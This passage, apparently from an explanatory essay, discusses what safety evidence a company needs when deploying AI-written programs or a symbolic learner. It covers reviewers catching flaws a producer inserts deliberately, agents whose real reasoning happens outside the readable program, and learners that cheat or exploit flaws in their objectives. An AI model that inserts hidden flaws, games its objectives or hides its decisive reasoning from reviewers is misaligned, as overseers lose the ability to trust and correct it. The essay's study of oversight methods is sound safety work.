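If the company deploys only the program, it needs evidence about that program. It should test the program on routes unlike those in the evaluator, since c14 failed badly on items of other kinds. It should also check which files and services the program can reach, and prove important properties where it can state them, such as that no lorry carries more than its limit. It also needs to know how well its reviewers detect flaws that a producer might insert deliberately. It can measure this by planting known flaws in similar programs and counting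 how many the reviewers find. If they find 45 out of 50, they would probably miss about one in ten flaws of similar difficulty.

An agent's code keeps changing as it acts, so the company should repeat its tests whenever the model, tools or memory change. It should also check whether the agent relies on the programs that people are reading. Having a readable program doesn't show that the agent used it for a particular decision, since Rodionov's agents did almost as well without maintaining one. A reviewer could change one rule in the agent's planning program and see whether the routes change as expected. If they don't, the decisive reasoning is happening elsewhere.

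Safety claims about a learner with no neural part require the most new evidence, because no such system comes close to the abilities of current language models. Nobody knows whether its programs would stay legible if it reached those abilities. Developers could find out by applying Kim's prediction test to programs of increasing size. They could also train the learner on flawed examples of one task and look for errors in others, to see whether shared routines spread bad behaviour as neural representations can.

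### Warnings and reassurances

It is reasonable to argue that little of today's safety evidence would apply to a different design. Most recent safety research studies transformers that read and write text. Its measurements apply to particular models, and a single new release weakened the evidence from chains of thought. With a symbolic learner, researchers would lose the interpretability lens, the written reasoning and the record of past behaviour all at once.

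There is also a reasonable case that much of today's safety evidence would still apply. The most successful program-writing systems all use neural networks, so research on those networks would still apply to the part of the system that writes the programs. The oldest problem, systems exploiting flaws in their objectives, has appeared both with and without neural networks. Researchers could also keep many of their experimental methods, such as hidden tests and changing one component to see what happens, even if they had to discard the numerical results.

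For the first two arrangements, the second view is closer to the truth, as long as the company doesn't mistake evidence about the producer for evidence about its program. For a learner without a neural part, whether the evidence still applies depends on whether it is a warning or a reassurance. H59 alone shows that symbolic learners can cheat, and that warning remains valid however the next system works. Astra's lower rate of flags is no evidence of how well a symbolic learner would behave. A company that switched to one would therefore still face many of the known dangers, but almost none of the evidence that developers have them under control would still apply.
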